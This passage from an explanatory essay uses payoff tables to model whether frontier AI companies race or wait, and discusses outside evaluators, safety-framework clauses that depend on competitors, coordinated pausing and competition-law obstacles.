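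### When each would wait if the other did

With the other numbers unchanged, racing alone could be worth 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the companies fear that a badly secured model would cause a disaster that hurt them too.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to wait if B waits and to race if B races. Both companies would be happy to wait together, but either might race out of fear that the other will. Let q be the chance, in A's view, that B waits. Waiting gives A an average score of 3q, and racing gives it 2q + (1 − q). A should wait when

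3q > 2q + (1 − q), or equivalently when q > 1/2.

An inspector that company A trusts can persuade it to wait without anyone facing a penalty. For example, A races if it thinks there is a 40% chance that company B will wait, but waits if the inspector raises that estimate to 90%.

More competitors make this harder. Suppose waiting is worthwhile only if every rival waits, and A is 90% sure that each one will, independently of the others. A is then 81% sure that two rivals will both wait, but only 48% sure that seven all will. It would wait with two rivals and race with seven. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* says OpenAI would find it difficult to get every leading developer to agree.

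Some evidence suggests that leading companies see themselves in this position. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support tools for slowing down together. But a company that always gains by racing would also say it was willing to wait, because it would like its rivals to wait. Actions that set a company back are better evidence than statements, so it matters whether Anthropic's delay set it back six weeks or two days.

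Companies may also race because each trusts itself most. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic might expect things to go well about 80% of the time if it leads, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. If OpenAI believed the same about itself, both companies would race for the sake of safety, and at least one would be wrong about being the safer leader.

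Amodei's main proposal for verification is to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, who could confirm that pretraining has not begun or that a new model is not being used for capabilities research for 14 days. They would still have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Evaluators at Anthropic can reassure its rivals, but Anthropic can get the same reassurance only if those rivals also let evaluators in.

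### Promises that depend on competitors

The companies' safety frameworks already make some safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI may adjust the requirements in its Preparedness Framework if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to delay development if all its close competitors have stronger safety measures.

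Such clauses protect a careful company from falling behind with no gain in safety, but if one developer drops a safeguard, a second may weaken its own and give a third the same excuse. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's limits each reduction, though many small reductions could still add up to a large one. The weakness of clauses that tighten safeguards is that no company will go first if every company promises only to follow the others.

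A company that delays voluntarily can break that deadlock. Amodei calls his version of this argument the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates praise a practice just to fit in, which could mislead other employers about its importance.

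Public announcements have a further advantage over private ones when each company would wait if it expected the others to. If Anthropic told OpenAI privately, OpenAI might be willing to wait but not know whether Google DeepMind had also been told. With a public announcement, each company knows that the others have seen it, which can help them settle on a common date or limit. It would not deter a company that would race regardless.

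*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways to go beyond announcements. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, have one auditor test all their models and pause if any model fails, or be legally required to test their models and pause when they find dangerous capabilities. Agreements between companies could break competition law, because rivals who agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that this risk may deter cooperation even when it would clearly help. A company that announces its own delay avoids much of this risk, but has no promise that its competitors will also pause.

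A legal duty could add the penalty missing from the first payoff table, but only for companies subject to the law. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A lead of that size could allow a short delay. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he considers an agreement with China necessary.
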